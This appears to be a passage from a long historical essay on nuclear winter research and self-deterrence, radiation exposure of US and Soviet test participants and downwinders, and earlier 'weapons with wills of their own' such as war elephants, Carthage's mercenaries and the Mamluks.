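In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists, known from their initials as TTAPS, published the first full study of nuclear winter in *Science*. Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons with about 10,400 explosions. They assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities would burn, with 100,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, and that 1.1% of the burned material would rise as smoke. For the suburbs, they assumed a much larger burned area, with less fuel per square kilometre but a higher share of the burned material rising as smoke.

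Inner cities: 12,000 × 100,000 × 0.011 ≈ 13 million tonnes

Suburbs: 230,000 × 15,000 × 0.036 ≈ 124 million tonnes

The total is about 137 million tonnes, above the roughly 100 million at which Sagan expected severe effects to begin. TTAPS calculated that average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, away from the coasts, would fall to about −20°C within a month. In another scenario, 1,000 small warheads with less than 1% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals burned the centres of 100 cities, and temperatures temporarily fell by as much as they do in an ice age.

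The United States and the Soviet Union had already exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air without causing a nuclear winter. Sagan argued that this did not count against the theory, because they had spread the tests over many years and held them above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

Critics had a better case against the TTAPS climate model. It was one-dimensional, so it tracked smoke vertically but not horizontally and could not represent winds bringing warmth from the oceans. Sagan admitted this, and thought a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30%. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used three-dimensional models at a civilian research centre and found a larger reduction. In 1986 they argued that the result would be closer to a "nuclear autumn".

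Schneider and Thompson did not deny that autumn temperatures in July would be a disaster for farmers. But their milder estimate weakens the strategic argument, because a leader might believe his country could survive the cooling. Scouras and colleagues report, however, that improved models in the early 1990s again showed land temperatures falling by 10 to 20 degrees.

### Smaller wars and famine

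Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when several of the same scientists studied the effects of a war between India and Pakistan. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) estimated that if each country used 50 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, the war would cause 44 million casualties and produce 6.6 million tonnes of soot.

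Later simulations usually put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. A 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues found that this would cool the world by 1.1°C in the first year and by as much as 1.6°C after five years. For a war between the United States and Russia, a 2007 study by Alan Robock and colleagues assumed 150 million tonnes and found that the world would cool by 7 to 8°C for years, with 45% less rain and snow. The TTAPS figures for cooling are larger partly because they cover only land, while these averages include the oceans.

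Robock and Toon (2012) argue in *Self-assured destruction* that an attack is suicidal if it causes famine in the attacker's own country, whether or not the enemy retaliates. They cite estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cut harvests in parts of the United States and China by about 20% for four years and 10% for a decade.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They modelled crops, fisheries and livestock for soot injections from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die at 47 million tonnes, which they associated with a much larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion at 150 million tonnes. These estimates depend on how people would react as well as on the weather, because governments might ban food exports or redirect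 grain from animals to people.

### How much burns, and how high it rises

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos published the most important challenge to this work in 2018. They modeled the same 100 bombs as Mills with the same climate model, but they simulated the fire in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. In their simulation, much less smoke reached the stratosphere. They found modest effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter.

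Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was "not typical" of what would follow an attack on crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. They thought Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and so missed the firestorm. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory varied the amount of fuel in their own simulation. The simulated smoke rose higher than in earlier studies, and the climate cooled more than in Reisner's study but recovered sooner than in Mills's.

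| Study | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | US–Russia, 150 million tonnes of smoke | World 7–8°C cooler for years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India–Pakistan, 100 small bombs | World up to 1.6°C cooler, over many years |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | The same 100 bombs | Modest effects for a few years |
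| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | The same 100 bombs | Stronger than Reisner's, shorter than Mills's |

Scientists largely agree on what would happen once the soot was in the stratosphere. They disagree about how much would get there, which depends on four quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough

Small disagreements about each of these multiply. If one team halves all four, its total is a sixteenth of the other's, and 5 million tonnes becomes about 300,000. The quantities also affect one another. More fuel makes a hotter fire, which sends its smoke higher, so a team that assumes little fuel also gets a low plume. (Intense fires tend to give off less smoke altogether, but more of it is soot.)

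Fuel estimates differ considerably even among scientists who expect a severe winter. Toon's group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from the number of people living there. Their total of 6.6 million tonnes is about 5,000 tonnes of soot per square kilometre burned, compared with only 1,100 tonnes of smoke per square kilometre in the TTAPS figures for inner cities. Toon's group may be right, because they assumed attacks on some of the most crowded places on earth. But a survey of the fuel in those cities would probably be more useful than another climate model.

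Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, instead explains the disagreement by where the scientists work. He argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to play them down because their employers benefit from a policy that keeps open the option of striking first. Ross, a historian, openly favours the university scientists, but he has a point about incentives. Edward Teller of Livermore spent years calling Sagan a propagandist, though he attacked the certainty of the predictions more than the predictions themselves.

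The estimates do not divide neatly between weapons laboratories and other researchers, however. An internal Livermore study from 1983 found that a full-scale war could cut sunlight by 90% and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to an account republished by Portside (2024). Wagman's team also worked at Livermore, and its results were less reassuring than those from Los Alamos. Schneider and Thompson, who lowered the estimates in the 1980s, did not work for a weapons laboratory.

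### Two official reviews

In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not say how much the world would cool in any scenario. It found relatively large uncertainties at the start of the process, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in how societies would respond.

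Some of the committee's criticisms give reason to doubt the more frightening studies. Many of those studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal when about half was more likely. Old city fires may also be a poor guide to how modern buildings burn. But the report does not rule out a severe winter. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming, to find out why their results differ.

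The United Nations General Assembly set up its own panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. The panel has 21 members and a deadline of 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It met in Geneva in September 2026 and has not yet reported. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study and that the United States abstained.

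The UN panel's members seem unlikely to agree easily. Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist, told the National Academies committee in 2023 that researchers should be "very even handed" because their work affects national security. Another member, Tomonaga, told reporters that the panel hoped to show nuclear states that a war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. That claim goes well beyond what the published studies support, and the panel's critics will probably remember it.

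### Sagan's argument against a first strike

The threat of retaliation is weaker against a leader who believes he can destroy the enemy's weapons first. Sagan thought nuclear winter gave such a leader another reason not to attack. He calculated that a convincing first strike on either superpower would need between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads to hit missile silos, bomber bases and command posts. His rough threshold for a climatic disaster was 500 to 2,000 warheads. The attacker might therefore have about ten days of victory before the cold arrived, "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate".

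Sagan's threshold depended heavily on the target. He estimated that a few hundred explosions over cities would reach it, but that it would take 2,000 to 3,000 powerful ground-level explosions at missile silos, many of which stand in farmland. An attacker who avoided cities might therefore hope to stay below the threshold. Sagan answered that many military targets lie close to cities or forests, particularly in Europe. He added that the victim's surviving missiles would probably be aimed at cities, but this is an argument about retaliation, not self-deterrence.

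The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, but American and Soviet scientists had studied nuclear winter openly, so Sagan expected leaders in both countries to learn of the danger and become more cautious.

### What leaders said and what they did

American and Soviet leaders certainly heard about nuclear winter. Congress held hearings and ordered a Pentagon report on it. President Reagan called it "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, he said there had once been no summer after a volcano erupted, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the next month, said in an interview in 2000 that the models had been a strong encouragement to act. Ross thinks Gorbachev took the danger much more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

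Gorbachev's remark is the best evidence that the research mattered, but he made it long afterwards, and it reflects well on him. There is less evidence from the time. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a CIA paper from December 1984 available at The Black Vault, states that the private views of Soviet leaders "are not known". The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that year that he saw no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence. He said Soviet sources mentioned nuclear winter only as a reason for Americans to accept Soviet arms control proposals.

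American officials also tended to treat nuclear winter as support for what they already believed. Scouras and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Rubinson, say that Reagan used it to justify his planned missile defences. The Pentagon concluded in its 1985 report that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already the purpose of American policy. Lawrence Badash records in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, his history of the dispute, that others dismissed it as just another of nuclear war's many horrors. Sagan, on the other side, did much the same as the officials, since he wanted large cuts in nuclear weapons and the threshold gave him a target number.

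The two governments did agree in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to reduce their long-range weapons, and by 2007 the world's arsenals had shrunk by about two-thirds. But the Cold War was ending in the same years, which is a simpler explanation for the cuts than fear of nuclear winter. If that fear had been the main reason, the governments would presumably have tried to get below Sagan's threshold or to stop aiming at cities. They never got below the threshold, and Scouras and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had changed their targeting to protect the climate. Warheads did become smaller, but Sagan noted in 1983 that this was already happening because missiles had become more accurate.

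Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the idea of nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms cuts. They did not look for secret studies, and war plans are among a government's most secret documents, so some influence may remain hidden. The idea probably helped Gorbachev argue for cuts that he had other reasons to seek.

### Why the fear of one's own attack restrains so little

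Gas that blows back reaches the attacker within minutes, and officers who were at Loos could describe it from experience. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, so a leader has to rely on scientists, who disagree about it, and he can find one who tells him not to worry.

Doubt about the science is most damaging when a leader also expects the enemy to attack. Suppose that an attack by either side would be enough to cause the winter if the science is right, and that a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that it is right. In a calm year, when he expects no attack, launching one would raise the chance of a winter from nothing to 50%. Now suppose there is a crisis, and he is 90% sure that the enemy is about to strike. The chance of a winter is already 45% if he holds back:

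0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Suppose a leader thinks the enemy is 90% likely to attack, and that a nuclear attack by either side has a 50% chance of causing a nuclear winter. He already faces a 45% risk of nuclear winter, and attacking first raises it only to 50%. If he thinks the science has just a 10% chance of being right, attacking raises the risk from 9% to 10%. He may well accept that for a chance to destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground. Because a nuclear winter would harm both sides whoever attacked first, self-deterrence is weakest in crises when leaders are most tempted to strike.

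Self-deterrence also adds little when the enemy can retaliate. A leader who expects to lose his largest cities within an hour already has a strong reason not to attack, and Scouras and colleagues doubt that the prospect of a failed harvest would affect his decision. The danger of nuclear winter would matter more in an attack on a country that could not retaliate, but such an attack would usually need only a few bombs, which would make little smoke.

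Governments have another reason to keep quiet about nuclear winter. The United States deters its enemies partly by persuading them that it would use its nuclear weapons if it had to. If American leaders said publicly that doing so would starve their own people, an enemy might conclude that they would never do it. The Pentagon's 1985 report warned against lowering American standards of deterrence in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain the Soviets, because nobody could be certain what the Soviets believed or how they would behave in a crisis.

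An aggressor could exploit the other side's caution. Sagan imagined a country that launches an attack just below the threshold for nuclear winter and hopes its victim will not dare to reply for fear of crossing it. He thought the plan would probably fail, because the victim might reply with a few bombs or wait some months until the smoke had cleared.

Finally, a government might respond to the danger by changing the weapon, as armies did when they moved from gas cylinders to gas shells. Small, accurate warheads that dig into the ground before they explode would start few fires, and Sagan thought even several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. He opposed building them unless both sides first made deep cuts in their larger weapons. A country with such warheads could attack without much fear for its own harvest, so its rival would have more reason to fear an attack.

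## Bomb tests that exposed the testers' own soldiers and citizens

Nuclear winter is still a prediction, but nuclear tests have already exposed the testing countries' own people to radiation. The United States carried out more than 230 tests in the open air between 1945 and the test ban of 1963, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Cancer Mortality at U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimates that 220,000 servicemen and civilian staff were present, about 90,000 of them in Nevada. Fallout also reached farms and towns downwind. The Soviet Union exposed its own soldiers and villagers in much the same way.

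### Desert Rock

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American commanders began planning for battles in which both sides would use nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *No Longer Classified* says the commanders had little idea what would happen to troops on such a battlefield. Between 1951 and 1957 the armed forces held eight exercises, called Desert Rock, at the Nevada test site.

At a 1953 bomb test named Annie, 1,181 soldiers took part in a troop manoeuvre. They watched the explosion from trenches two miles from the tower that held the bomb, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the army picked 20 reporters to go with them. In exercises of this kind, the troops moved closer to the explosion site after the shock wave had passed.

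The army held the exercises to practise tactics and to make soldiers less afraid of radiation. The Los Angeles Times' *Brass Wanted to 'Erase' Soldiers' Fear of Radiation* describes secret Pentagon papers in which officers argued that the bombing of Japan had left soldiers with an exaggerated fear of radiation, and that the exercises would give them "an emotional vaccination". A briefing paper of 27 February 1953 set the aim of removing "the folklore and superstition regarding atomic explosions", above all about radiation. At least 40,000 men took part in the eight exercises.

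A few officers volunteered to watch the explosion from closer than the rest, at a distance they had themselves calculated to be safe. Their limit was 10 roentgens of radiation exposure. Their badges recorded an average of 14 roentgens, and according to a Pentagon memorandum the true dose was probably 24 rem. (The rem, a later unit that accounts for harm to the body, is roughly equal to a roentgen for gamma rays. The present limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year.)

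### Totskoye

On 14 September 1954 the Soviet army held its own exercise near Totskoye, in the Orenburg region of Russia. An aircraft dropped a 40-kiloton bomb, which exploded 350 metres above the ground. Soon afterwards 45,000 soldiers marched through the area, more than the Pentagon's minimum count for all eight Desert Rock exercises. The stated purpose was to practise breaking through heavily fortified lines with nuclear weapons.

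The height of the explosion probably spared the men some fallout, because a bomb that explodes in the air lifts less soil than one on a tower. Because of Soviet secrecy, outsiders have much poorer evidence about these men's doses, and about what their officers told them, than they have for the Americans. The Soviet exercise came three years after the first Desert Rock, so the Americans were not copying it.

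### What American officials knew

President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994. The committee reviewed the government's records and reported on them in *The Bomb Tests*, a chapter of its 1995 report. Many of the records come from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the test sites.

In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept its own workers at least seven miles from an explosion, and troops at the first exercise stayed at that distance too. Early in 1952 the Pentagon asked to station soldiers about four miles away. Shields Warren, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, objected on safety grounds. But Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told the Pentagon that the Commission "would enter no objection" if the army took proper precautions.

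The Pentagon then ordered a study of how close troops could safely go to a nuclear blast in peacetime. The December 1952 report recommended a higher limit for soldiers than for AEC staff, because soldiers would be exposed much less often. The report also stated that there was "no known tolerance for nuclear radiation", meaning nobody had proved that even a small dose was harmless. For the spring of 1953, the Pentagon set a limit of 6 roentgens for a series of tests, while the AEC allowed its own workers 3 roentgens in thirteen weeks.

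These limits prevented immediate radiation sickness and were far stricter than some officers wanted. Brigadier General James Cooney had recommended accepting 100 roentgens in a single exposure. The average dose in the surviving records was below 1 rem.

The officials did not know how much a small dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer years later, an important question that scientists still argue about. But the 1952 report is good evidence that the Pentagon knew the question was open, and less than three months later it was treating soldiers' worries about radiation as superstition in its briefing paper. Some of those worries may well have been exaggerated, but the army was asking its men to be more confident than its own study justified.

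At a Pentagon medical meeting in 1950, one military participant had said that many men on combat missions would not come back, so the prospect that "you may get cancer 20 years later" was "just of no significance to us". This is a reasonable way to think about men who will probably die in battle, but not about men on a training exercise, nearly all of whom could expect to be alive in 20 years.

Other officials took the long-term danger more seriously. In 1952 the Navy considered spraying radioactive material on ships to make its training more realistic, but its Bureau of Medicine refused because the material might get inside sailors' bodies. In 1956 Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that "the only good exposure is zero". He complained that a commander could approve a dose above the limit with a signature, adding, "I do not believe that overexposures are washed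 away by edict."

The government also expected some of the men to fall ill and claim compensation. After the Bikini tests of 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was reportedly "very much afraid" of such claims. In 1947 advisers to the Veterans Administration (VA) recommended an Atomic Medicine Division whose existence would be confidential, and suggested publicising a radioisotope research programme instead. The VA's inspector general later concluded that the secret division never operated. But a 1959 memorandum praised the doctor in charge for keeping classified records to help judge claims, and the Advisory Committee could not find those records.

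Record-keeping at the exercises was also poor. In the 1953 series, only 2,282 of 17,062 participants are known to have received a badge that measured their dose. The army's policy was to issue one badge to each platoon of manoeuvre troops and one to each busload of observers. Uncertainty about small doses doesn't excuse this, since it was a reason to measure them.

### Downwind

Soldiers spent a few days near the explosions, but people who lived downwind stayed in the fallout and ate food grown in it. Iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, was a particular danger. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and the iodine passes into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, collects iodine, so a child who drinks the milk fresh may get a much larger dose in the thyroid than in the rest of the body.

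The National Cancer Institute estimated these doses county by county. East Idaho News' *The government is paying Idahoans who got sick after nuclear bomb tests* (2026) reports that four of the five most affected counties in the country were in Idaho, several hundred miles north of the test site. Distance was a poor guide to exposure. A county average is also a poor guide, because it depends on assumptions about what people drank. A child who drank milk from the family's own cow could have received a far higher dose than a neighbour who drank none.

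Cheryl Poxleitner, who grew up on Idaho farms, told the same outlet that she and her sister were diagnosed with thyroid cancer within months of each other. She suspects that the milk they drank caused it. Two cases are not enough to confirm this, since sisters share genes as well as food, and people who were never near fallout also get thyroid cancer.

The Trinity test of July 1945 had already spread fallout over New Mexico. The test was secret, so people living nearby had no warning. Tina Cordova founded the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium to seek compensation for them and has campaigned for roughly two decades.

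*Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* reconstructs the doses of 3,183 people from 146 settlements in Kazakhstan, close to the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Most of them were under 21 when the fallout first reached them. More than four in five never moved away between 1949 and 1962, so their exposure went on for years.

### The leukaemia cluster and later studies

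On 31 August 1957 a bomb named Smoky exploded on a tower in Nevada. Twenty years later the federal Center for Disease Control noticed an apparent excess of leukaemia among the soldiers who had been there. Its researchers eventually counted ten cases among some 3,200 men, compared with the four expected from national rates. They found 112 cancers of all kinds, slightly fewer than the 117.5 expected. The recorded radiation doses were too low to explain the leukaemias.

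Chance could explain them. If four cases are expected, ten or more will turn up about once in 120 such groups. That seems rare, but there were many tests, and people noticed Smoky because of its cluster. In 30 groups of the same size, the probability that at least one would have ten or more cases is:

1 − (1 − 1/120)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.22

A later and much longer follow-up, *Mortality among Military Participants at the 1957 PLUMBBOB Nuclear Weapons Test Series* (2016), covers 12,219 veterans of the series that included Smoky. By 2010, 27 of the Smoky men had died of leukaemia (excluding one slow-growing type), nearly twice the 14 or so expected from national rates. The other men in the series had 47 such deaths, slightly fewer than expected. The risk did not rise with radiation dose, although it should have if radiation had caused the excess.

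A much larger 1985 study of 46,000 test participants turned out to include 4,500 men who had not been at the tests and to omit 15,000 who had. Its replacement, the National Academies' *The Five Series Study*, compared about 70,000 participants with nearly 65,000 similar servicemen who had not taken part. Leukaemia deaths were 14% higher among the participants, or about 25 extra deaths, but a difference this size could have arisen by chance. The study would probably have needed four times as many men to settle the question. The increase was statistically significant among the men who had been in Nevada, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

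The largest follow-up traced 114,270 men from seven test series and Trinity for up to 65 years, using newly reconstructed doses. Leukaemia again did not rise with dose. The average bone marrow dose was about 0.6 rem. Even at the upper limit of the study's estimate, that would raise leukaemia deaths by only about 2%. If the doses are roughly right, radiation can't account for a 14% excess.

Studies that compare test participants with other people have sometimes found more leukaemia among the participants, but studies that compare large doses with small ones have not found more at the larger doses. The reconstructed doses could be wrong, particularly for men who never wore a radiation badge, and such errors can hide a real link between dose and leukaemia. Official counts differ even for the men with the highest doses. The Advisory Committee was told that about 1,200 men at all the tests had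 received more than 5 rem, but the general in charge of the records told Congress in 1994 that there were about 1,600 at Desert Rock alone.

Alternatively, the participants may have differed from other people in ways unrelated to radiation. Enlisted men smoked heavily, for example, and cigarettes came with their rations. The comparison group can also be unusual. A British study found 28 cases of leukaemia and multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) among test veterans and six in a matched group. But the veterans' rates were only slightly above the national average, while the matched group's were oddly low.

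The Advisory Committee explained why even a real effect would be hard to find. It multiplied the number of men by their average dose in rem and by the estimated risk of a fatal cancer per rem:

220,000 × 0.6 × 0.0008 ≈ 106 extra deaths

About 48,000 of these men would die of cancer anyway. A total of that size can vary by a couple of hundred through chance alone, which is more than the expected effect. An earlier official estimate was only about 12 extra deaths, and no study of death rates could show which figure was closer. The tests may therefore have killed around a hundred of the servicemen without causing a detectable rise in cancer deaths. This calculation excludes people who lived downwind.

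### The Soviet threat as a reason

American commanders believed that a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could begin at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times. This explains fairly well why they wanted troops who would not panic near a nuclear explosion. The official text *Military On-Site Training and Observation* claimed that manoeuvres at 18 tests had been "of real value" as training, though the people who organised them had an interest in saying so.

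The Soviet threat explains the details less well, since it did not require the army to leave most of its men without radiation badges or the Veterans Administration to plan for claims in secret. Cost and convenience also mattered. When Britain and Canada urged a limit of 0.9 roentgens a week, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that it would make testing in Nevada impractical.

The people who made these decisions mostly did not bear the risk. Dean let soldiers stand three miles closer than his own staff, and 81% of the men at Smoky were enlisted. The officers who volunteered at Desert Rock were an exception, since they chose their distance and received some of the largest doses. The families downwind had no say. A government can therefore hurt its own country with a weapon while the people in charge have little personal reason to stop.

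### The test ban and compensation

After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the American and Soviet governments continued testing nuclear weapons underground. By then, at least, neither needed to spread fallout over its own people to keep developing its weapons.

Compensation took much longer. The VA denied some of the veterans' claims because the government maintained that their doses had been safe. The Smoky cluster helped change this, and under a 1988 law, veterans who had been at a test and developed a listed disease no longer had to prove that radiation had caused it. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which also covered civilians downwind and uranium workers.

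The 1990 act covered only part of the exposed area. In Utah, according to FOX 13's *More Utahns now eligible for downwinder cancer compensation*, it paid $50,000 to people who had spent two years in the southern part of the state between 1951 and 1958 and later developed a listed cancer. It excluded Idaho, despite the fallout in four of its counties. The act lapsed in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it, doubled the payment to $100,000 and extended coverage to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico.

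By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived act. It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000. A month earlier, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026), nearly 50,000 claims were still pending.

These totals do not measure how many people the tests harmed. The law presumes that a listed cancer came from fallout, so it pays some people who would have fallen ill anyway. It also refuses others whose cancers may have come from the tests. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) reports that two of Cordova's close friends have prostate and bone cancer, which do not qualify. In July 2026 members of Congress announced plans for a bill that would cover more illnesses and places and allow another 15 years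 for claims.

Under the present law, the deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. People who were living near Trinity when the bomb went off were about 80 or older by the time they could claim anything.

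## Earlier weapons with wills of their own: elephants, mercenaries and slave soldiers

Wind carried fallout from the bomb tests to the testers' own citizens. Bombs, gas and germs have no aims, but armies have also relied on animals and people, who do, and some of these turned on the side that had brought them. The danger came partly from what they wanted, such as escape for an elephant in pain or wages for an unpaid soldier.

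### War elephants

In 255 BC Carthage, the North African city that fought Rome for control of the western Mediterranean, faced a Roman invasion. It hired a Spartan, Xanthippus, to retrain its army, and he placed nearly a hundred elephants in a single line in front of the infantry. The elephants trampled the Roman ranks, and only about two thousand Romans escaped. According to the Greek historian Polybius, the news so frightened the Roman troops in Sicily that for two years they refused to fight on level ground.

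Around 250 BC the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal, who had brought 140 elephants to Sicily, decided that the Romans had lost their nerve and marched on Panormus, now Palermo. The Roman commander, Caecilius, kept most of his men inside the walls and sent out light troops with orders to throw javelins at any elephant that came near, then take cover in a trench. Polybius says the elephants' drivers wanted to impress Hasdrubal, so they charged ahead and chased these troops to the trench, where the elephants came under fire from the trench and the wall at once. The wounded animals turned and ran back through the Carthaginian infantry, trampling men and breaking up the ranks, and Caecilius attacked before the line could re-form.

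The elephants ran into their own army because it was in their way as they fled the javelins, not because they had changed sides. Much the same thing happened in 209 BC, when a Roman officer struck the leading elephant in Hannibal's line with the spike of a standard. It turned back into the one behind and threw the rest into confusion. Plutarch writes that the elephants caused the greatest slaughter among the Carthaginians. More than 8,000 Carthaginians reportedly died, though Roman cavalry killed many of them.

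By 207 BC the Carthaginians had a way to stop elephants that turned on their own side. That year another Hasdrubal, Hannibal's brother, fought the Romans at the river Metaurus in Italy. The Roman historian Livy writes that Hasdrubal's elephants disordered the Roman front at first, but as the noise grew they stopped obeying and wandered between the two armies. Each driver carried "a carpenter's chisel and a mallet", in the translation that *Flaubert's elephants* (2007) quotes. If his elephant attacked its own side, he set the chisel between its ears, where the head joins the neck, and drove it in. Livy credits Hasdrubal with introducing the method and says the drivers killed more elephants that day than the enemy did. That may mean only half a dozen or so, since Appian's *War against Hannibal* gives Hasdrubal fifteen elephants and Mommsen's *The History of Rome* gives him only ten.

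The chisel worked only if the driver was still on the elephant's back. At Panormus the Romans captured ten elephants with their drivers, but the others had thrown theirs. Ammianus Marcellinus, in *Res Gestae* (translated 1935), describes Persian drivers in the fourth century AD riding with knives tied to their right hands, apparently to avoid losing them, because they remembered a disaster at Nisibis in which elephants had crushed masses of the Persians' own men. A driver who still had some control could withdraw an elephant instead of killing it, as drivers on the wings did with their wounded elephants at Zama in 202 BC, according to Appian's *The Punic Wars*.

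Commanders who issued chisels knew of the danger, but they kept using elephants because they could win battles, especially against troops who had never faced them. Elephants were also useful in sieges. Dmitriev (2022), in *The Sasanian Elephant Corps Revisited*, reads Ammianus as describing wooden towers on the elephants' backs, from which Persian soldiers attacked the defenders of a fortress. Some of the reasons for using elephants may not have been military. Charles, in *The Rise of the Sassanian Elephant Corps*, links their use to Persian ideas of kingship.

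### Carthage's hired army

When its first war with Rome ended in 241 BC, Carthage owed back pay to a large hired army in Sicily. Gesco, the officer who shipped the men to Carthage, sent them in small groups so that the government could pay each group and send it away before the next arrived. But the government was short of money and kept them all in the city, hoping that together they would agree to take less. When they became unruly, it moved them to the town of Sicca and made them take their families and baggage.

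Polybius, whose history is the main account of the revolt that followed, thought Carthage had made two great mistakes. It had gathered a huge number of mercenaries in one place without a citizen army to match them, and it had let go of the mercenaries' families and goods, which could have served as hostages.

As another safeguard, Carthage hired men of many nations, including Iberians, Gauls, Ligurians, Balearic islanders, Greeks and Libyans. Polybius accepts that such a mixed army could not easily unite against its officers. But once the men were angry, the mixture made them almost impossible to calm. No general spoke all their languages, and in the end the only phrase that all the men understood was the call to stone a speaker. The officers who translated for the general sometimes told their men the opposite of what he had said.

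More than 20,000 mercenaries marched to Tunis, close to Carthage. The frightened government agreed to their pay claims, so the mercenaries asked for the value of the horses they had lost, and then for overdue grain rations at the highest wartime price. Gesco arrived with money and began to pay them nation by nation.

This might have ended the mutiny, but two of its leaders feared a settlement. Spendius was a runaway Roman slave who faced torture and death if his master recovered him. Mathos, a Libyan, had been prominent in the protests and expected to be punished for them. He warned the other Libyans that once the foreigners had taken their pay and gone home, Carthage would take revenge on those who remained. The mutineers seized Gesco and the money.

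The revolt spread quickly. Carthage had taken half the Libyan peasants' crops during the war with Rome, and some 70,000 Libyans now joined Mathos. Most of the original mutineers were Libyans too, so this was partly a rising of Carthage's own subjects. The hired garrison of Sardinia also rebelled, and the force Carthage sent against it changed sides and crucified its commander.

The Carthaginian general Hamilcar Barca at first let his prisoners either join him or go free. The rebel leaders feared that their men would accept this offer, so they persuaded them to mutilate and kill Gesco and the other captives, about 700 in all. After that, no rebel could count on a pardon. Hamilcar began killing his prisoners as well, and eventually he trapped more than 40,000 rebels in the hills, starved them and slaughtered them. The war lasted three years and four months. Rome used Carthage's exhaustion to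 take Sardinia and demand another 1,200 talents of silver.

Polybius tells the story as a warning to anyone who employs mercenaries, and he may have made the men seem worse than they were. But even in his account, the trouble began when their employer tried to avoid paying them.

The Carthaginians kept hiring soldiers. They recruited more to fight the rebels, and thirty years later Hasdrubal's army at the Metaurus consisted largely of Spaniards, Gauls and Ligurians. The Carthaginians knew the danger well, but they had no citizen army large enough to fight Rome.

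### Machiavelli's dilemma

In chapter 12 of *The Prince*, written in the early sixteenth century, Machiavelli argues that careful selection doesn't protect employers like Carthage from their mercenaries. In his view, an able captain will pursue his own greatness, either by oppressing his employer or by oppressing others against his employer's wishes, and an incapable one will lose the war.

Machiavelli considers the objection that anyone with an army would behave as mercenaries do. He answers that a prince should command in person and a republic should send its own citizens, replacing any who prove incompetent. This control keeps command with people who already have a stake in the state.

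Machiavelli's "always" is too strong. Xanthippus was as able a mercenary as Carthage ever hired, and he sailed home soon after his victory. Polybius thought he was wise to avoid the jealousy that a successful foreigner attracts. Citizen generals weren't always dependable either. Hamilcar and his colleague Hanno quarrelled so badly during the revolt that they missed several chances to win. But an employer can't know in advance whether a mercenary captain will leave as Xanthippus did, and the skill that makes a captain worth hiring also makes him dangerous if he has plans of his own.

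### Soldiers bought as boys

Some rulers tried to deal with this by shaping their soldiers' loyalties from childhood. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, James Miller (2026) describes how the Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe, many of them Turkish, and raised them as elite cavalry known as Mamluks. The sultans cut the boys off from their families and homelands and converted them to Islam. The boys legally belonged to the ruler, and as adults they had no local base of support except his court.

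For a time this gave the sultans an excellent army that beat the Crusaders and kept order at home. Then the sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during a war, when his Mamluk officers controlled the main field army, the forts and the treasury. In 1250 they killed his heir and took power, and former slaves became sultans.

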